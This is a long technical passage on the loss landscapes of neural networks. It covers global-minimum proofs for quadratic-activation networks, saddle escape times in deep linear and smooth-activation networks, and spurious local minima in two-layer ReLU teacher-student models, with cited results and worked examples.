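Let rᵢ = xᵢᵀMxᵢ − yᵢ be the error on example i, and let G = (1/n) Σ rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ be the gradient of F with respect to M. The gradient of L with respect to W is 2WG, so WG = 0 at a critical point. The proof has two cases.

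1. W has rank d. Then some matrix A satisfies AW = I, and multiplying WG = 0 by A gives G = 0. Since F is convex, M minimises it over all matrices.
2. W has rank below d. As k ≥ d, there is a unit vector u, with one entry per neuron, such that Wᵀu = 0. Choose any unit vector v in input space and replace W by W + t·uvᵀ, which adds t·uⱼ·v to neuron j. The terms of first order in t contain Wᵀu and vanish, so M becomes exactly M + t²vvᵀ. The loss changes by t²vᵀGv plus a term of order t⁴, which means that the curvature in this direction is 2vᵀGv. At a second-order critical point it cannot be negative for any v, so G is positive semidefinite.

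To finish the second case, let N be any other positive semidefinite matrix. Convexity gives F(N) ≥ F(M) + ⟨G, N⟩ − ⟨G, M⟩, where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The last term is ⟨WG, W⟩ = 0, and ⟨G, N⟩ ≥ 0 because both matrices are positive semidefinite. So F(N) ≥ F(M), and W is a global minimum.

A network with too few neurons can have a spurious local minimum. For example, two neurons with weights (√6, 0) and (0, √3) exactly fit the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) with labels 6, 3, 9 and 9. A single neuron at (0, √7) outputs 0, 7, 7 and 7, and its loss is 7.5. This is a local minimum, and it is spurious because a neuron at (√8, 0) has loss 1.875. Shifting the neuron to (p, √7) raises the loss by about 4.5p². Here G is the diagonal matrix with entries −2.5 and 0, so the loss can still decrease in the convex problem. If we add a second neuron with zero weights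 and move it to (p, 0), the loss falls by about 2.5p². Moving the single neuron sideways adds 7p² to this change because it also changes the off-diagonal entries of M. The second neuron avoids this increase, so the point becomes a strict saddle.

### Output weights of both signs

A sum of squares is never negative, so this network cannot fit negative labels. Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, multiply each square by a fixed output weight and train only W. They prove that if at least d output weights are positive and at least d are negative, which requires k ≥ 2d, then for the squared loss and any data set, all local minima are global and all saddles are strict.

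The proof applies the rank argument separately to the neurons with positive output weights and those with negative output weights. If either group has rank d, then G = 0 as before. Otherwise each group has its own vector u. Perturbing the positive group shows that G has no negative eigenvalue, and perturbing the negative group shows that it has no positive one, so G = 0.

The condition G = 0 means Σ rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ = 0, which is a system of d(d+1)/2 linear equations in the n errors rᵢ. For almost every choice of inputs with d ≤ n ≤ d(d+1)/2, the only solution is rᵢ = 0 for all i, so the network fits the data exactly, whatever the labels. With 20-dimensional inputs, a network of width 40 can fit any labels on almost any 210 data points, and it does so at every second-order critical point.

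Soltanolkotabi and colleagues need only k ≥ d when a teacher network generates the labels. The teacher's non-zero output weights must all have the same sign, the student must have at least d output weights of that sign and none of the opposite sign, and the teacher's weight matrix must have full rank. The number of examples must be between d and a constant times d².

Their experiments suggest that gradient descent often succeeds on much narrower networks. With 100 examples and 20 inputs, they counted a teacher as a success if gradient descent reached a global minimum from all ten random starts. The fitted success rate passed one half at a width of about 5.5 (110 weights), whereas the theorem requires a width of 20. These runs started from random output weights and may also have trained them, so they do not test exactly the network in the theorem.

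### Fewer neurons than inputs

In *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, Du and Lee (2018) set all output weights to 1 and add the weight decay penalty (λ/2)‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Since ‖W‖² is the trace of M, the penalty is linear in M and the proof above still works, with G + (λ/2)I in place of G. For k ≥ d, they extend the result to any twice-differentiable loss that is convex in the network's output, including the logistic loss.

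Their second theorem covers k < d and requires k(k+1)/2 > n, which holds whenever k ≥ √(2n). For 10,000 examples the smallest such width is 141, even with 1,000 inputs. The theorem also requires adding a term ⟨C, WᵀW⟩ to the loss, where C is a random positive semidefinite matrix of size at most δ, drawn from a distribution with a density. C is drawn once and stays fixed, so this is not smoothing. With probability 1 over the choice of C, all local minima of the new loss are global and all its saddles are strict. At the new loss's global minimum, the original loss with weight decay is at most δ‖W*‖² above its own minimum, where W* is a minimiser of that original loss.

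The proof of the second theorem shows that W has rank below k at every critical point, so the vector u exists again. The first-order condition is WQ = 0, where Q is the sum of G, C and a multiple of the identity. If W had rank k, then Q would have at least k independent null vectors. Symmetric d × d matrices with that property form a set of dimension d(d+1)/2 − k(k+1)/2. For a given Q, the matrix C also depends on the n derivatives of the loss on the examples, which adds at most n dimensions. The choices of C that allow W to have rank k at a critical point therefore form a set of dimension less than d(d+1)/2, and a random C avoids this set with probability 1. A theorem of Haeffele and colleagues then replaces the argument used in the second case above.

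In the test with 100 examples and 20 inputs, this theorem would require width 14. That is closer than 20 to the observed 5.5, but still well above it. In the experiment, the total number of weights matters more than either theorem accounts for.

Weight decay also bounds the gap between test loss and training loss. Du and Lee show that, for standard Gaussian inputs, n ≥ d log d examples and weights with ‖W‖ ≤ B, the gap is at most a constant times B²√(d/n), with high probability. The bound does not depend on the width. If k₀ neurons with weight vectors of length at most R can represent the target, B² is at most k₀R², and the number of examples needed for a fixed gap grows as d·k₀². The bound assumes that the loss is Lipschitz in the network's output, which excludes the squared loss on unbounded outputs. Earlier, *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks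 with Quadratic Activations* (2017) obtained a generalisation result for this kind of network by treating each xxᵀ as a linear measurement of the teacher's matrix.

### Joining the landscape to an escape theorem

Neither Soltanolkotabi and colleagues nor Du and Lee carry out the second step of the recipe. Both cite theorems on escaping saddles without checking the theorems' conditions. Those conditions do not hold over the whole weight space, because the squared loss is quartic in W and its curvature therefore grows with the square of the weights.

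The gap is easy to close if all output weights are 1, because the loss then limits the size of the weights. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. The average output over the examples is at least μ‖W‖² and at most the average label ȳ plus √(2L). If the inputs span the whole space, then μ > 0 and ‖W‖² ≤ (ȳ + √(2L))/μ. With weight decay, ‖W‖² ≤ 2L/λ for any inputs. Small gradient steps do not raise the loss, and the argument can be adjusted for the small random steps of perturbed gradient descent, so the weights stay inside a ball of some radius R.

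Inside that ball the Hessian has Lipschitz constant ρ ≤ 12κR, where κ is the largest value of (1/n) Σ(xᵢᵀNxᵢ)² over symmetric matrices N whose squared entries sum to 1. This matches the constant 12√Γ that Jin and colleagues use for matrix factorisation, where κ = 1. For the population loss with standard Gaussian inputs, κ = d + 2, so ρ grows only polynomially with d.

The landscape also has the margins that the escape theorem needs. Suppose k > d, so that a vector u with Wᵀu = 0 exists at every W, and take an ε-second-order stationary point. Then WG has size at most ε/2, and no eigenvalue of G is below −½√(ρε). The convexity step from the proof now gives

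L(W) − min L ≤ ½ε‖W‖ + ½√(ρε)·tr M*,

where M* is a global minimiser and tr M* its trace. With weight decay, G again includes the term (λ/2)I. For small ε the second term dominates, so a loss within δ of the minimum requires ε of order δ². Perturbed gradient descent needs about 1/ε² steps, hence about 1/δ⁴. This is a polynomial training time for any data set, but at δ = 0.01 it means 10⁸ steps before constants.

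Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prove a bound of the same form when k > d, the output weights are equal, the inputs are Gaussian, and the number of examples is between constant multiples of d log d and d². If the output weights are 1 and the teacher's matrix has trace 1, a gradient of 0.01 and curvature no lower than −0.1 guarantee a loss below 0.09. A network with all weights at zero typically has a loss between 0.5 and 1.5.

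When the output weights have both signs, a positive and a negative neuron can grow together without changing M, so a low loss no longer bounds the weights. Weight decay restores the bound. If every output weight is 1 or −1, the penalty acts on M as the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues, which is convex, and the two-sided argument still holds.

The conclusion for Du and Lee's narrow networks is weaker. Their guarantee holds with probability 1 but doesn't measure how strongly the saddles curve downward, so it gives no polynomial bound on the number of steps. With weight decay and the squared loss, gradient descent with a small enough step stays bounded and converges, because the loss is a polynomial. The results on random starting points then rule out convergence to strict saddles, so the limit is a global minimum with probability 1, but how many steps it takes to get close is unknown.

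### How many examples, and how long

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) later studied narrower networks with Gaussian inputs, trained by gradient flow on the empirical loss with weight decay. The student and teacher widths are fixed fractions of d, and the number of examples is a fixed multiple of d². With enough neurons, though still fewer than d, gradient flow reaches the same minimiser as it does with d or more. Below that threshold, the final solution depends on the width, and the squared distance to it shrinks as 1/t instead of 1/t³.

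For a teacher of width 0.3d and vanishing weight decay, their formulas put the threshold at a width of about 0.54d. A student at least that wide recovers the teacher exactly from about 0.33d² examples, whereas a student of width 0.3d needs 0.255d². Extra neurons raise the number of examples required, but only up to the threshold width. The derivation uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics and assumes that the late stages of training do not depend on the early ones. Simulations with d = 100 match its predictions closely. Without weight decay, the assumption fails when examples are scarce, and the result of training depends on the size of the initial weights.

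Martin and colleagues also explain why narrow networks can do so well. Under their assumption, late training behaves like gradient flow on the squared distance between M and a noisy copy of the teacher's matrix, plus weight decay. All local minima of that simpler loss are global at every width. The one-neuron example above shows that some empirical losses have local minima that are not global, so the result depends on random inputs in high dimension.

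Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, study SGD that uses each example once. Their teacher has r neurons with perpendicular weight vectors, and the output weight of neuron j is proportional to j^(−a). A random start has an overlap of about 1/√d with each teacher direction, so it lies near a saddle. The overlap with direction j grows at a rate proportional to neuron j's output weight, so SGD learns that direction after a time proportional to jᵃ log d. With a = 1, the tenth direction takes ten times as long as the first. The loss plateaus and then drops for each direction, and for a > ½ the many drops add up to a smooth power law.

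For a > ½, about d examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For a < ½, the bound is about d·r^(1+a), though Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that d·r is enough. Kernel methods, including networks in the linearised regime, need about d² examples. With 3,200 inputs, they need about 10 million examples, compared with 3,200 times logarithmic factors for the analysed algorithm when a > ½. Unlike ordinary SGD, this algorithm keeps the neurons' weight vectors perpendicular and of length 1, and fits their sizes in a separate final step.

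### Why the proof fails for cubes and ReLUs

The proof relies on the squared activation because moving a neuron from zero to tv then changes M by t²vvᵀ, a second-order change that the Hessian captures. With the cubic activation z³, the loss is still convex in the three-way array Σ aⱼwⱼ⊗wⱼ⊗wⱼ, where aⱼ are the output weights. But the same move changes that array by a term of order t³, which the Hessian does not capture.

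*Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (Ibragimov, Mukhammadiev and Salimova, 2026) classifies every critical point for networks with cubic activation, one input, trained output weights and biases, and a straight-line target. Three neurons can represent the target exactly, yet spurious local minima exist at every width. For the target x on the interval [−1, 1], all of these minima compute 1.4x³, the best-fitting multiple of x³, with loss 0.107. At such a minimum the neurons are rescaled copies of one neuron. Exactly one copy slopes in the same direction as the target, and the others slope against it. If two or more slope with the target, the point is a saddle. This fits the classification of split neurons by Ding and colleagues, since the single neuron's inner Hessian has no positive eigenvalue. Ibragimov and colleagues cite earlier work that found no spurious local minima for the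 squared activation in the same setting.

The proof fails for ReLU at the second-order condition. With fixed output weights, the Hessian of the squared loss is the sum of two parts. The first contains the errors multiplied by the activation's second derivative, and the second is an average of squares, which is never negative. For the squared activation, the first part produces the term vᵀGv. For ReLU, the second derivative is zero away from the kink, so only the second part remains. Every critical point where no example lies at a kink therefore satisfies the second-order condition, however high its loss. For example, if every neuron's weighted input is negative on every example, the output, the gradient and the Hessian are all zero, whatever the labels.

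The vector u does not help either, because its changes cancel across neurons. They cancel because the derivative of z² is proportional to z, whereas the derivative of ReLU is 0 or 1. Allen-Zhu and colleagues warn against ignoring the Hessian at ReLU's kink. They smooth the loss instead, which moves examples across the kink and turns the jump in slope into curvature that a second-order argument can use.

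## Deep networks started near zero

A network with L layers of weights multiplies L matrices, so if all its weights have size t, its output has size about t^L. With three or more layers, the Hessian at zero therefore does not show that a lower loss lies nearby, just as with a cubic activation.

Deep linear networks are the simplest case. They have no activation functions and compute W_L⋯W₂W₁x, where each W is a weight matrix. They can represent only linear maps, but their loss is non-convex in the weights.

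### Every local minimum is global

*Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) describes every critical point of a linear network with one hidden layer and the squared loss. The result assumes that the input covariance matrix is invertible and that Σ, the covariance matrix of the best linear predictions of the labels, has distinct positive eigenvalues. At a critical point, the network computes the least-squares map followed by a projection onto some of the eigenvectors of Σ. Each eigenvector included lowers the loss by its eigenvalue. The only minimum includes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, as many as the width allows, and all other critical points are saddles.

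For example, take two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and the loss ½‖W₂W₁ − D‖², where D is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The network can fit neither entry, only the 1, only the 2, or both, and the loss is then 2.5, 2, 0.5 or 0. With the unused neurons at zero, the Hessian has four negative eigenvalues when the network fits neither entry, two when it fits only the 1, and one when it fits only the 2. An early conference paper by Baldi describes the same pattern, in which saddles with lower loss have fewer directions leading out of them.

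Baldi and Hornik stated without proof that the main features carry over to linear networks with more hidden layers. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that for any depth and widths, under similar assumptions on the data, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. With one hidden layer all saddles are strict, but with two or more some are not. Kawaguchi left open how to deal with those saddles efficiently.

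Later work simplified and extended the part about minima. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) shows that each local minimum of a deep linear network corresponds to a local minimum of a shallow one. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result from the squared loss to any convex differentiable loss and shows that it can fail if the loss is not differentiable.

Kawaguchi also extended the result to deep ReLU networks, but only by assuming that the inputs and weights do not affect which paths through the network are active. In a real ReLU network, both determine which paths are active.

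### Saddles without negative curvature

The three-weight loss ½(uvw − 1)², whose Hessian at the origin is zero, also has strict saddles. Its gradient is (uvw − 1)(vw, uw, uv), so its critical points, apart from the global minima, are the points on the three coordinate axes, where at least two weights are zero. At (u, 0, 0) the Hessian has eigenvalues u, −u and 0, so the point is a strict saddle whenever u ≠ 0. The negative curvature shrinks to zero as u approaches zero, but the loss still falls from the origin along u = v = w = t, where it equals ½(t³ − 1)², as t increases from 0.

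The origin is therefore a spurious second-order critical point, so the landscape step of the two-step recipe fails even though every local minimum is global. Adding neurons does not help, because in a linear network with three or more layers the Hessian at the origin is zero at every width.

Weight decay makes this worse, although it keeps the weights bounded in networks with squared activations. Adding (λ/2)(u² + v² + w²) to the loss makes the curvature at the origin λ in every direction, which turns the origin into a spurious local minimum. With λ = 0.01, the total loss is 0.5 at the origin and 0.015 at u = v = w = 1. If all three weights equal s, gradient flow near the origin follows s′ ≈ s² − λs, so weights that start below 0.01 shrink to zero.

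*The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) classifies all critical points by their second derivatives, under similar assumptions on the data. Let r be the rank of the product W_L⋯W₁, which is the number of components the network has fitted, and let r_max be the width of the narrowest layer, including input and output.

| Components fitted | Kind of critical point |
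|---|---|
| The r_max largest | Global minimum |
| Any r that are not the r largest | Strict saddle |
| The r largest, with r < r_max | Strict saddle, unless the point is tightened |
| The r largest, with r < r_max, tightened | Saddle without negative curvature |

To define "tightened", Achour and colleagues arrange the weight matrices in a circle, with the matrix of correlations between inputs and labels joining the last to the first. Removing two weight matrices leaves two stretches of the circle. A point is tightened if, for every pair of weight matrices removed, the product of the matrices in at least one stretch has rank r.

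The condition comes from the second-order change in the loss when two layers move at once. This change depends on both stretches. If each has rank above r, it can carry a signal that the network does not yet use, so the two layers together can start to fit a new component. They cannot do so if either stretch has rank r, because the components already fitted use all of that rank.

A point is tightened if at least three of its weight matrices have rank r, because removing any two matrices leaves at least one of the three in a stretch. The origin is therefore tightened in every linear network with at least three layers. In a two-layer network, removing both matrices leaves only the data matrix and an empty stretch, which acts as the identity. Both have full rank, so no saddle of a two-layer network is tightened.

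A deep network can compute the same map at a strict saddle and at a non-strict one. For the target D above, a network of three 2 × 2 matrices has saddles where the product is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0. If all three matrices have rank 1, the saddle has no negative curvature. If the middle matrix is the identity, changing the outer two together can start to fit the second entry, so the saddle is strict.

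Achour and colleagues tested how much the difference matters for Adam, a widely used variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. They trained a five-layer linear network on random data, starting it near a saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Adam left strict saddles quickly, but near non-strict ones it typically stayed on a plateau for many epochs (passes through the data). Someone watching the loss could mistake such a plateau for a global minimum.

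### The time needed to leave

The delay is easiest to calculate for a chain of L equal weights s with the loss ½(s^L − 1)². Under gradient flow each weight follows s′ = (1 − s^L)s^(L−1), which is close to s^(L−1) while s is small. Under this approximation, growing from ε to 1 takes time ln(1/ε) with two layers and (ε^−(L−2) − 1)/(L − 2) with more.

| Layers | Time from ε = 0.01 | Time from ε = 0.001 |
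|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 99 | 999 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 333,000 | 333 million |

For nearly all of this time, s stays close to its starting value. With four layers, it grows only from 0.01 to 0.014 in the first half.

Theorems about strict saddles do not help here. The result on random starting points requires negative curvature at the saddle, and without it the starting points that lead to a saddle can fill a large region. For example, on x₁² + x₂³, gradient flow converges to the saddle at the origin from every point with x₂ > 0, which is half the plane.

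The guarantee for noisy gradient descent does not cover the origin either. It applies at nearby points, but the bounds there are too loose to be useful. With four weights at 0.01, the most negative curvature is −0.0003. This meets Jin and colleagues' condition for an escape direction only if ε is below 9 × 10⁻⁸, assuming ρ = 1, and 1/ε² is then more than 10¹⁴ steps. Plain gradient descent with step size 0.1 leaves after about 50,000 steps.

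### From saddle to saddle

The same scaling holds for full matrices. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) fixed the width, multiplied a random Gaussian initialisation by α and let α go to zero. Under gradient flow, the time needed to leave the origin is of order log(1/α) for two layers and α^−(L−2) for L > 2 layers.

Their main theorem applies to any differentiable convex cost on the product matrix whose gradient at zero has a single largest singular value. As α → 0, the network leaves the origin like a network with one neuron per hidden layer, up to a rotation of the hidden layers, and approaches a saddle where the product has rank 1. They prove this with probability 1 for two or three layers, but only with probability at least ½ for deeper networks, because they cannot rule out that gradient flow gets stuck at the origin or at saddles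 connected to it.

If a three-layer network with target D starts with each weight matrix equal to 0.01 times the identity, the matrices stay diagonal and their two diagonal entries evolve separately. The entry with target 2 grows at twice the rate of the other and rises sharply at about t = 50, which lowers the loss from 2.5 to 0.5. The loss stays there until the other entry rises sharply at about t = 100.

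Jacot and colleagues conjecture that gradient flow passes through a sequence of saddles in this way, with the rank of the product rising each time until the network fits the data. This is hard to prove for two reasons. First, gradient flow might reach the second saddle along a bad direction, though adding noise near the saddle could prevent this. Second, for three or more layers, the second saddle has a more complicated shape than the origin, with positive curvature in some directions and zero curvature in the directions that lead out.

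Achour and colleagues left open whether the saddles that training approaches are strict. Jacot and colleagues settle this for the first saddle after the origin, in the limit of small initial weights. At this saddle the weight matrices are balanced, meaning that W_ℓW_ℓᵀ = W_{ℓ+1}ᵀW_{ℓ+1} for neighbouring layers, so they all have the same rank as their product. With at least three layers, the saddle is therefore tightened and not strict, meaning that it has no negative curvature.

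Jacot and colleagues trained a four-layer network of width 100 to complete a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3. The loss plateaued three times, once for each saddle they predicted. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) shows a similar series of plateaus for two-layer linear networks with diagonal weight matrices.

### Smooth activations

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extended the escape times to networks with activations such as tanh, GELU and SiLU. The activation σ must be smooth near zero and have a bounded derivative, with σ(0) = 0 and σ′(0) > 0. The network has one output and is trained by gradient flow on the squared population loss. Initially, the first r weight matrices have size ε, while the rest have size about one and pass signals on without weakening them much.

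Their proof rests on a balance law between neighbouring layers. In linear and ReLU networks, gradient flow keeps ‖W_{ℓ+1}‖² − ‖W_ℓ‖² constant. The reason is that multiplying either matrix by 1 + s has the same effect on the output. With a general activation the effects differ, because scaling W_ℓ changes the input z of the activation, while scaling W_{ℓ+1} changes its output. To first order in s, the difference is proportional to

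zσ′(z) − σ(z),

which is zero for linear and ReLU activations. For tanh it is about −⅔z³. At z = 0.01 that is −7 × 10⁻⁷, while the activation's output is 0.01. The law therefore holds almost exactly while the signals are small. A matrix version of the law also controls the directions in which neighbouring layers grow.

The balance law keeps the r small layers growing together, which reduces the whole network to two numbers. One is the factor g by which the first layer amplifies the part of the input that is correlated with the label. The other is the overlap λ between the network's output and the linear part of the target. Up to constants, a larger λ drives the growth of g², and a larger g speeds up the growth of λ at a rate proportional to g^(2(r−1)). This feedback makes λ grow like g^r, and g then follows

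g′ ≈ Γg^(r−1), where Γ = ‖E[yx]‖.

Γ is the length of the correlation vector between the label y and the input x. Except for the factor Γ, this is the equation of the scalar chain with r in place of the total number of layers. The time until g reaches a fixed small threshold is therefore of order

- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2,
- ε^−(r−2)/Γ for r ≥ 3.

The total depth and the width affect only the constant factor in the escape time. In the scalar chain, ten weights that start at 0.01 take about 10¹⁵ units of time to escape. If seven of them start at 1 instead, the other three take about 99.

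The change at r = 3 matches the classification by Achour and colleagues. In a linear network whose first r matrices are zero and whose other matrices have full rank, the point is not critical for r = 1, is a strict saddle for r = 2, and has no negative curvature for r ≥ 3.

According to Rawal and DeWeese, the network's output also grows along the single direction E[yx] during the escape, even if the target combines several non-linear features. Its overlaps with these features therefore all rise in fixed proportions. If the inputs have equal variance in every direction, growth along E[yx] can reduce the loss by no more than linear regression would.

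Rawal and DeWeese fitted the unknown constant at one value of ε and used it to predict the escape times at the others. The predictions closely matched simulations of the population loss for r from 1 to 6. With r = 4, the constant stayed within about 0.4% for tanh, GELU and SiLU when ε rose from 12% to 18% of the escape threshold, and drifted by about 10% at 60% of the threshold. When Rawal and DeWeese rotated two features of the target so that their correlations with the input partly cancelled, the escape slowed as Γ predicts. Across 18 conditions, predictions of the escape time from Γ had an average error of 0.8%, against 38% for a measure that ignores cancellation.

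The values of Γ for the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 were calculated from the training examples. One constant fitted on MNIST also predicted the times for CIFAR-10, both with targets built from the class labels and with artificial targets. The predictions held under full-batch gradient descent and SGD, although the theorem covers only gradient flow.

The theorem also excludes ReLU, which is not smooth at zero, and covers only the first escape. It requires Γ > 0. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and the labels come from a teacher with squared activations, as in the previous section, Γ is zero and the theorem does not apply.

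Finally, the overlap λ must initially be at least a positive constant times ε^r. Changing the sign of the last layer changes the sign of λ, so at most half of all Gaussian starts meet this condition. Starts in the other half can fail. In the three-weight loss, gradient flow from u = v = 0.01 and w = −0.01 shrinks all three weights roughly as 1/(100 + t) and converges to the origin. Such a start is exceptional because the two smallest weights must be exactly equal in size. Otherwise the smallest weight passes through zero and the product starts to grow.

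### Deep ReLU networks

The loss of a deep ReLU network can have kinks at the origin, so it can't be Taylor-expanded there. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, replace the loss with a simpler one, Tr(GᵀY), where Y is the matrix of the network's outputs on the training examples and G is the derivative of the cost with respect to these outputs at zero. In a network with L layers and no biases, multiplying all weights by c > 0 multiplies Y by c^L.

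Escape directions play the role of the Hessian's eigenvectors. An escape direction is a setting θ of the weights, with norm √L, where the gradient of the simpler loss is −sθ for some speed s > 0. If gradient flow on this loss starts at a small multiple c₀ of θ, the weights stay a multiple c of θ, and c follows c′ = s·c^(L−1). The scalar chain has the same equation, so with three or more layers escape takes time of order c₀^−(L−2).

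Bantzis and colleagues prove that the fastest escape direction gets closer to rank 1 with depth. In layer ℓ, the singular values after the first account for at most a share of order 1/√ℓ of the squared weights. The signals entering the ReLUs also become mostly non-negative, so the deeper layers act almost linearly. To prove this, they show that a fast escape requires most layers to be close to rank 1, and that once the signal is close to rank 1 in one layer, it stays so in all later layers.

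The theorem's constants are large. For eight evenly spaced points on the unit circle with labels alternating between +1 and −1, Bantzis and colleagues found a three-layer escape direction with speed ½. If deeper networks have no faster escape direction, the theorem applies only after about layer 1,400, and its bound on the share drops below 100% only after about layer 115,000.

The same dataset shows that the early layers can be more complex. If every layer must have rank 1, the best speed is √2 − 1, or about 0.414, but the direction with speed ½ has a first layer of rank 2. Gradient descent restricted to weights of fixed norm found directions faster than 0.414 more often as the width grew. Earlier work had shown that finding the fastest direction is NP-hard even for shallow networks, so in the worst case gradient descent might need exponentially many neurons to find it.

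When a six-layer ReLU network was trained on MNIST from small weights, the loss plateaued twice. After the first plateau, each layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second dominant value emerged towards the end of training. The plateaus were less distinct with four layers. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that training passes through a sequence of saddles, as in linear networks, but their proofs cover only the first escape.

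### Starting further from zero

Whether a start counts as near zero depends on the network's depth and width. In a chain of twenty weights that each start at 0.5, the initial product is about 10⁻⁶, and the formula for the scalar chain gives an escape time of about 14,600. Achour and colleagues cite proofs that gradient descent can take exponential time on deep linear networks of width 1 from standard starts, but takes only polynomial time on wide enough ones. They also show that gradient descent meets no saddles without negative curvature on these wide networks.

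Jacot and colleagues measured the distance from a random start to the nearest saddle and to the nearest global minimum. They gave the weights a variance of w^(−γ), where w is the width, and let the width grow.

- For γ < 1, the start approaches a global minimum and moves away from all saddles. For four layers and γ = 0.75, a network 100 times wider starts 5.6 times closer to a minimum and 1.8 times further from a saddle. Training then falls into the linearised regime. In their experiments, the plateaus disappeared as the width grew.
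- For γ = 1, both distances stay roughly constant. Plateaus occur, but they do not lengthen with width.
- For γ > 1, the start approaches a saddle. With γ = 2, a network 100 times wider starts 10 times closer to it, and the plateaus grow longer.

Rawal and DeWeese's theorem suggests a less drastic change, which is to give at most two layers small initial weights. The delay then grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, however deep the network is.

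Starting far from the saddles also changes which solution gradient descent finds. Jacot and colleagues trained linear networks to complete a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 from 20% of its entries. In the linearised regime, the solutions had almost full rank, and their test error was no lower than if they had predicted zero everywhere. With γ > 1, the test error approached zero, but wider networks took longer to train.

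## Two-layer ReLU networks that learn from a teacher network

Saddles slow the training of deep networks that start near zero, but most runs eventually escape. A two-layer ReLU network can instead get stuck at a local minimum with positive loss, which noisy gradient descent does not escape. The landscape condition, that every local minimum is global, therefore fails for these networks. Adding neurons partly solves this problem.

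Researchers study this problem in the teacher–student setting described in the first section. The teacher has k hidden neurons with weight vectors v₁, …, v_k, and the student has n hidden neurons with weight vectors w₁, …, wₙ. Both networks add up the outputs of their neurons, with no biases and with every output weight equal to 1. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and training lowers the population loss

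L = ½E[(Σᵢ max{0, wᵢ·x} − Σⱼ max{0, vⱼ·x})²].

If n ≥ k, the global minimum is zero. "Over-parameterised" here means n > k.

Expanding the square leaves only products of two neurons, and each product has a closed form:

E[max{0, w·x} max{0, v·x}] = ‖w‖‖v‖(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2π,

where θ is the angle between w and v. The loss therefore depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. Averaging over Gaussian inputs also smooths out the kinks of ReLU, so this loss has a Hessian wherever no student neuron has all its weights at zero.

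### Spurious minima at equal width

In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) proved that when the teacher and student each have k neurons, and the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the loss has spurious local minima for every k from 6 to 20.

They had no formula for the critical points, so they ran gradient descent to find candidates and then proved with a computer that a true minimum lies next to each one. Suppose that at a candidate with loss L₀ the gradient has length at most ε, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is λ > 0, and the third derivatives nearby are at most B. At distance t from the candidate, in any direction, the loss is at least

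L₀ − εt + ½λt² − (B/6)t³.

If ε is tiny, the quadratic term outweighs the other two at some small radius r. The loss everywhere on the sphere of radius r is then higher than at its centre, so the point with the lowest loss in the ball lies strictly inside and is a local minimum. For six neurons, r was about 10⁻⁷ and the loss at the candidate was 0.025. The loss cannot fall fast enough to reach zero within that distance, so the minimum is spurious. Safran and Shamir bounded all these quantities in exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors.

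At the six-neuron minimum, five student neurons each nearly copy a different teacher neuron, with a component of 0.99 along it. Along the sixth teacher neuron, these five each have a component of 0.31, while the sixth student neuron has a component of −0.60 and so points the wrong way. The errors largely cancel. Since max{0, z} = ½z + ½|z|, the linear part of the output depends only on the sum of the weight vectors. Along the sixth teacher neuron, that sum is 5 × 0.31 − 0.60, or about 0.94, close to the teacher's value of 1. Turning the sixth student neuron around would make this sum too large unless the other five also moved.

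The student network at this minimum explains about 97.5% of the variance in the labels, since its loss is 0.025 and the best constant prediction has a loss of 1.02. But the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the minimum is positive (0.0047), so a method guaranteed only to reach a second-order critical point may stop there.

The minima are also easy to hit. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent on the population loss from 1,000 random starts for each pair of widths and checked the end points with the same computer proof. The shares that ended at a spurious minimum include these:

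| Teacher neurons | Student of equal width | Student with one extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

No run ended at a spurious minimum when the student had at least two more neurons than the teacher and at most 20 in total. When the student and teacher each had fewer than six neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum.

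The result does not depend on the exact choice of teacher. It holds in any input dimension d > k, and if the teacher's weight vectors are independent Gaussian vectors, it holds with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast in d. This is because such vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length when d is large, and a minimum with positive curvature in every direction persists under a small change in the loss.

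### What one extra neuron does

The argument about split neurons from the first section carries over to this loss. Split a student neuron w into λw and (1 − λ)w, where λ lies between 0 and 1, and move the copies apart, to λw + u and (1 − λ)w − u. The output changes noticeably only for inputs near the neuron's kink, where w·x is close to zero, and to leading order the loss changes by

uᵀHu / (2λ(1 − λ)).

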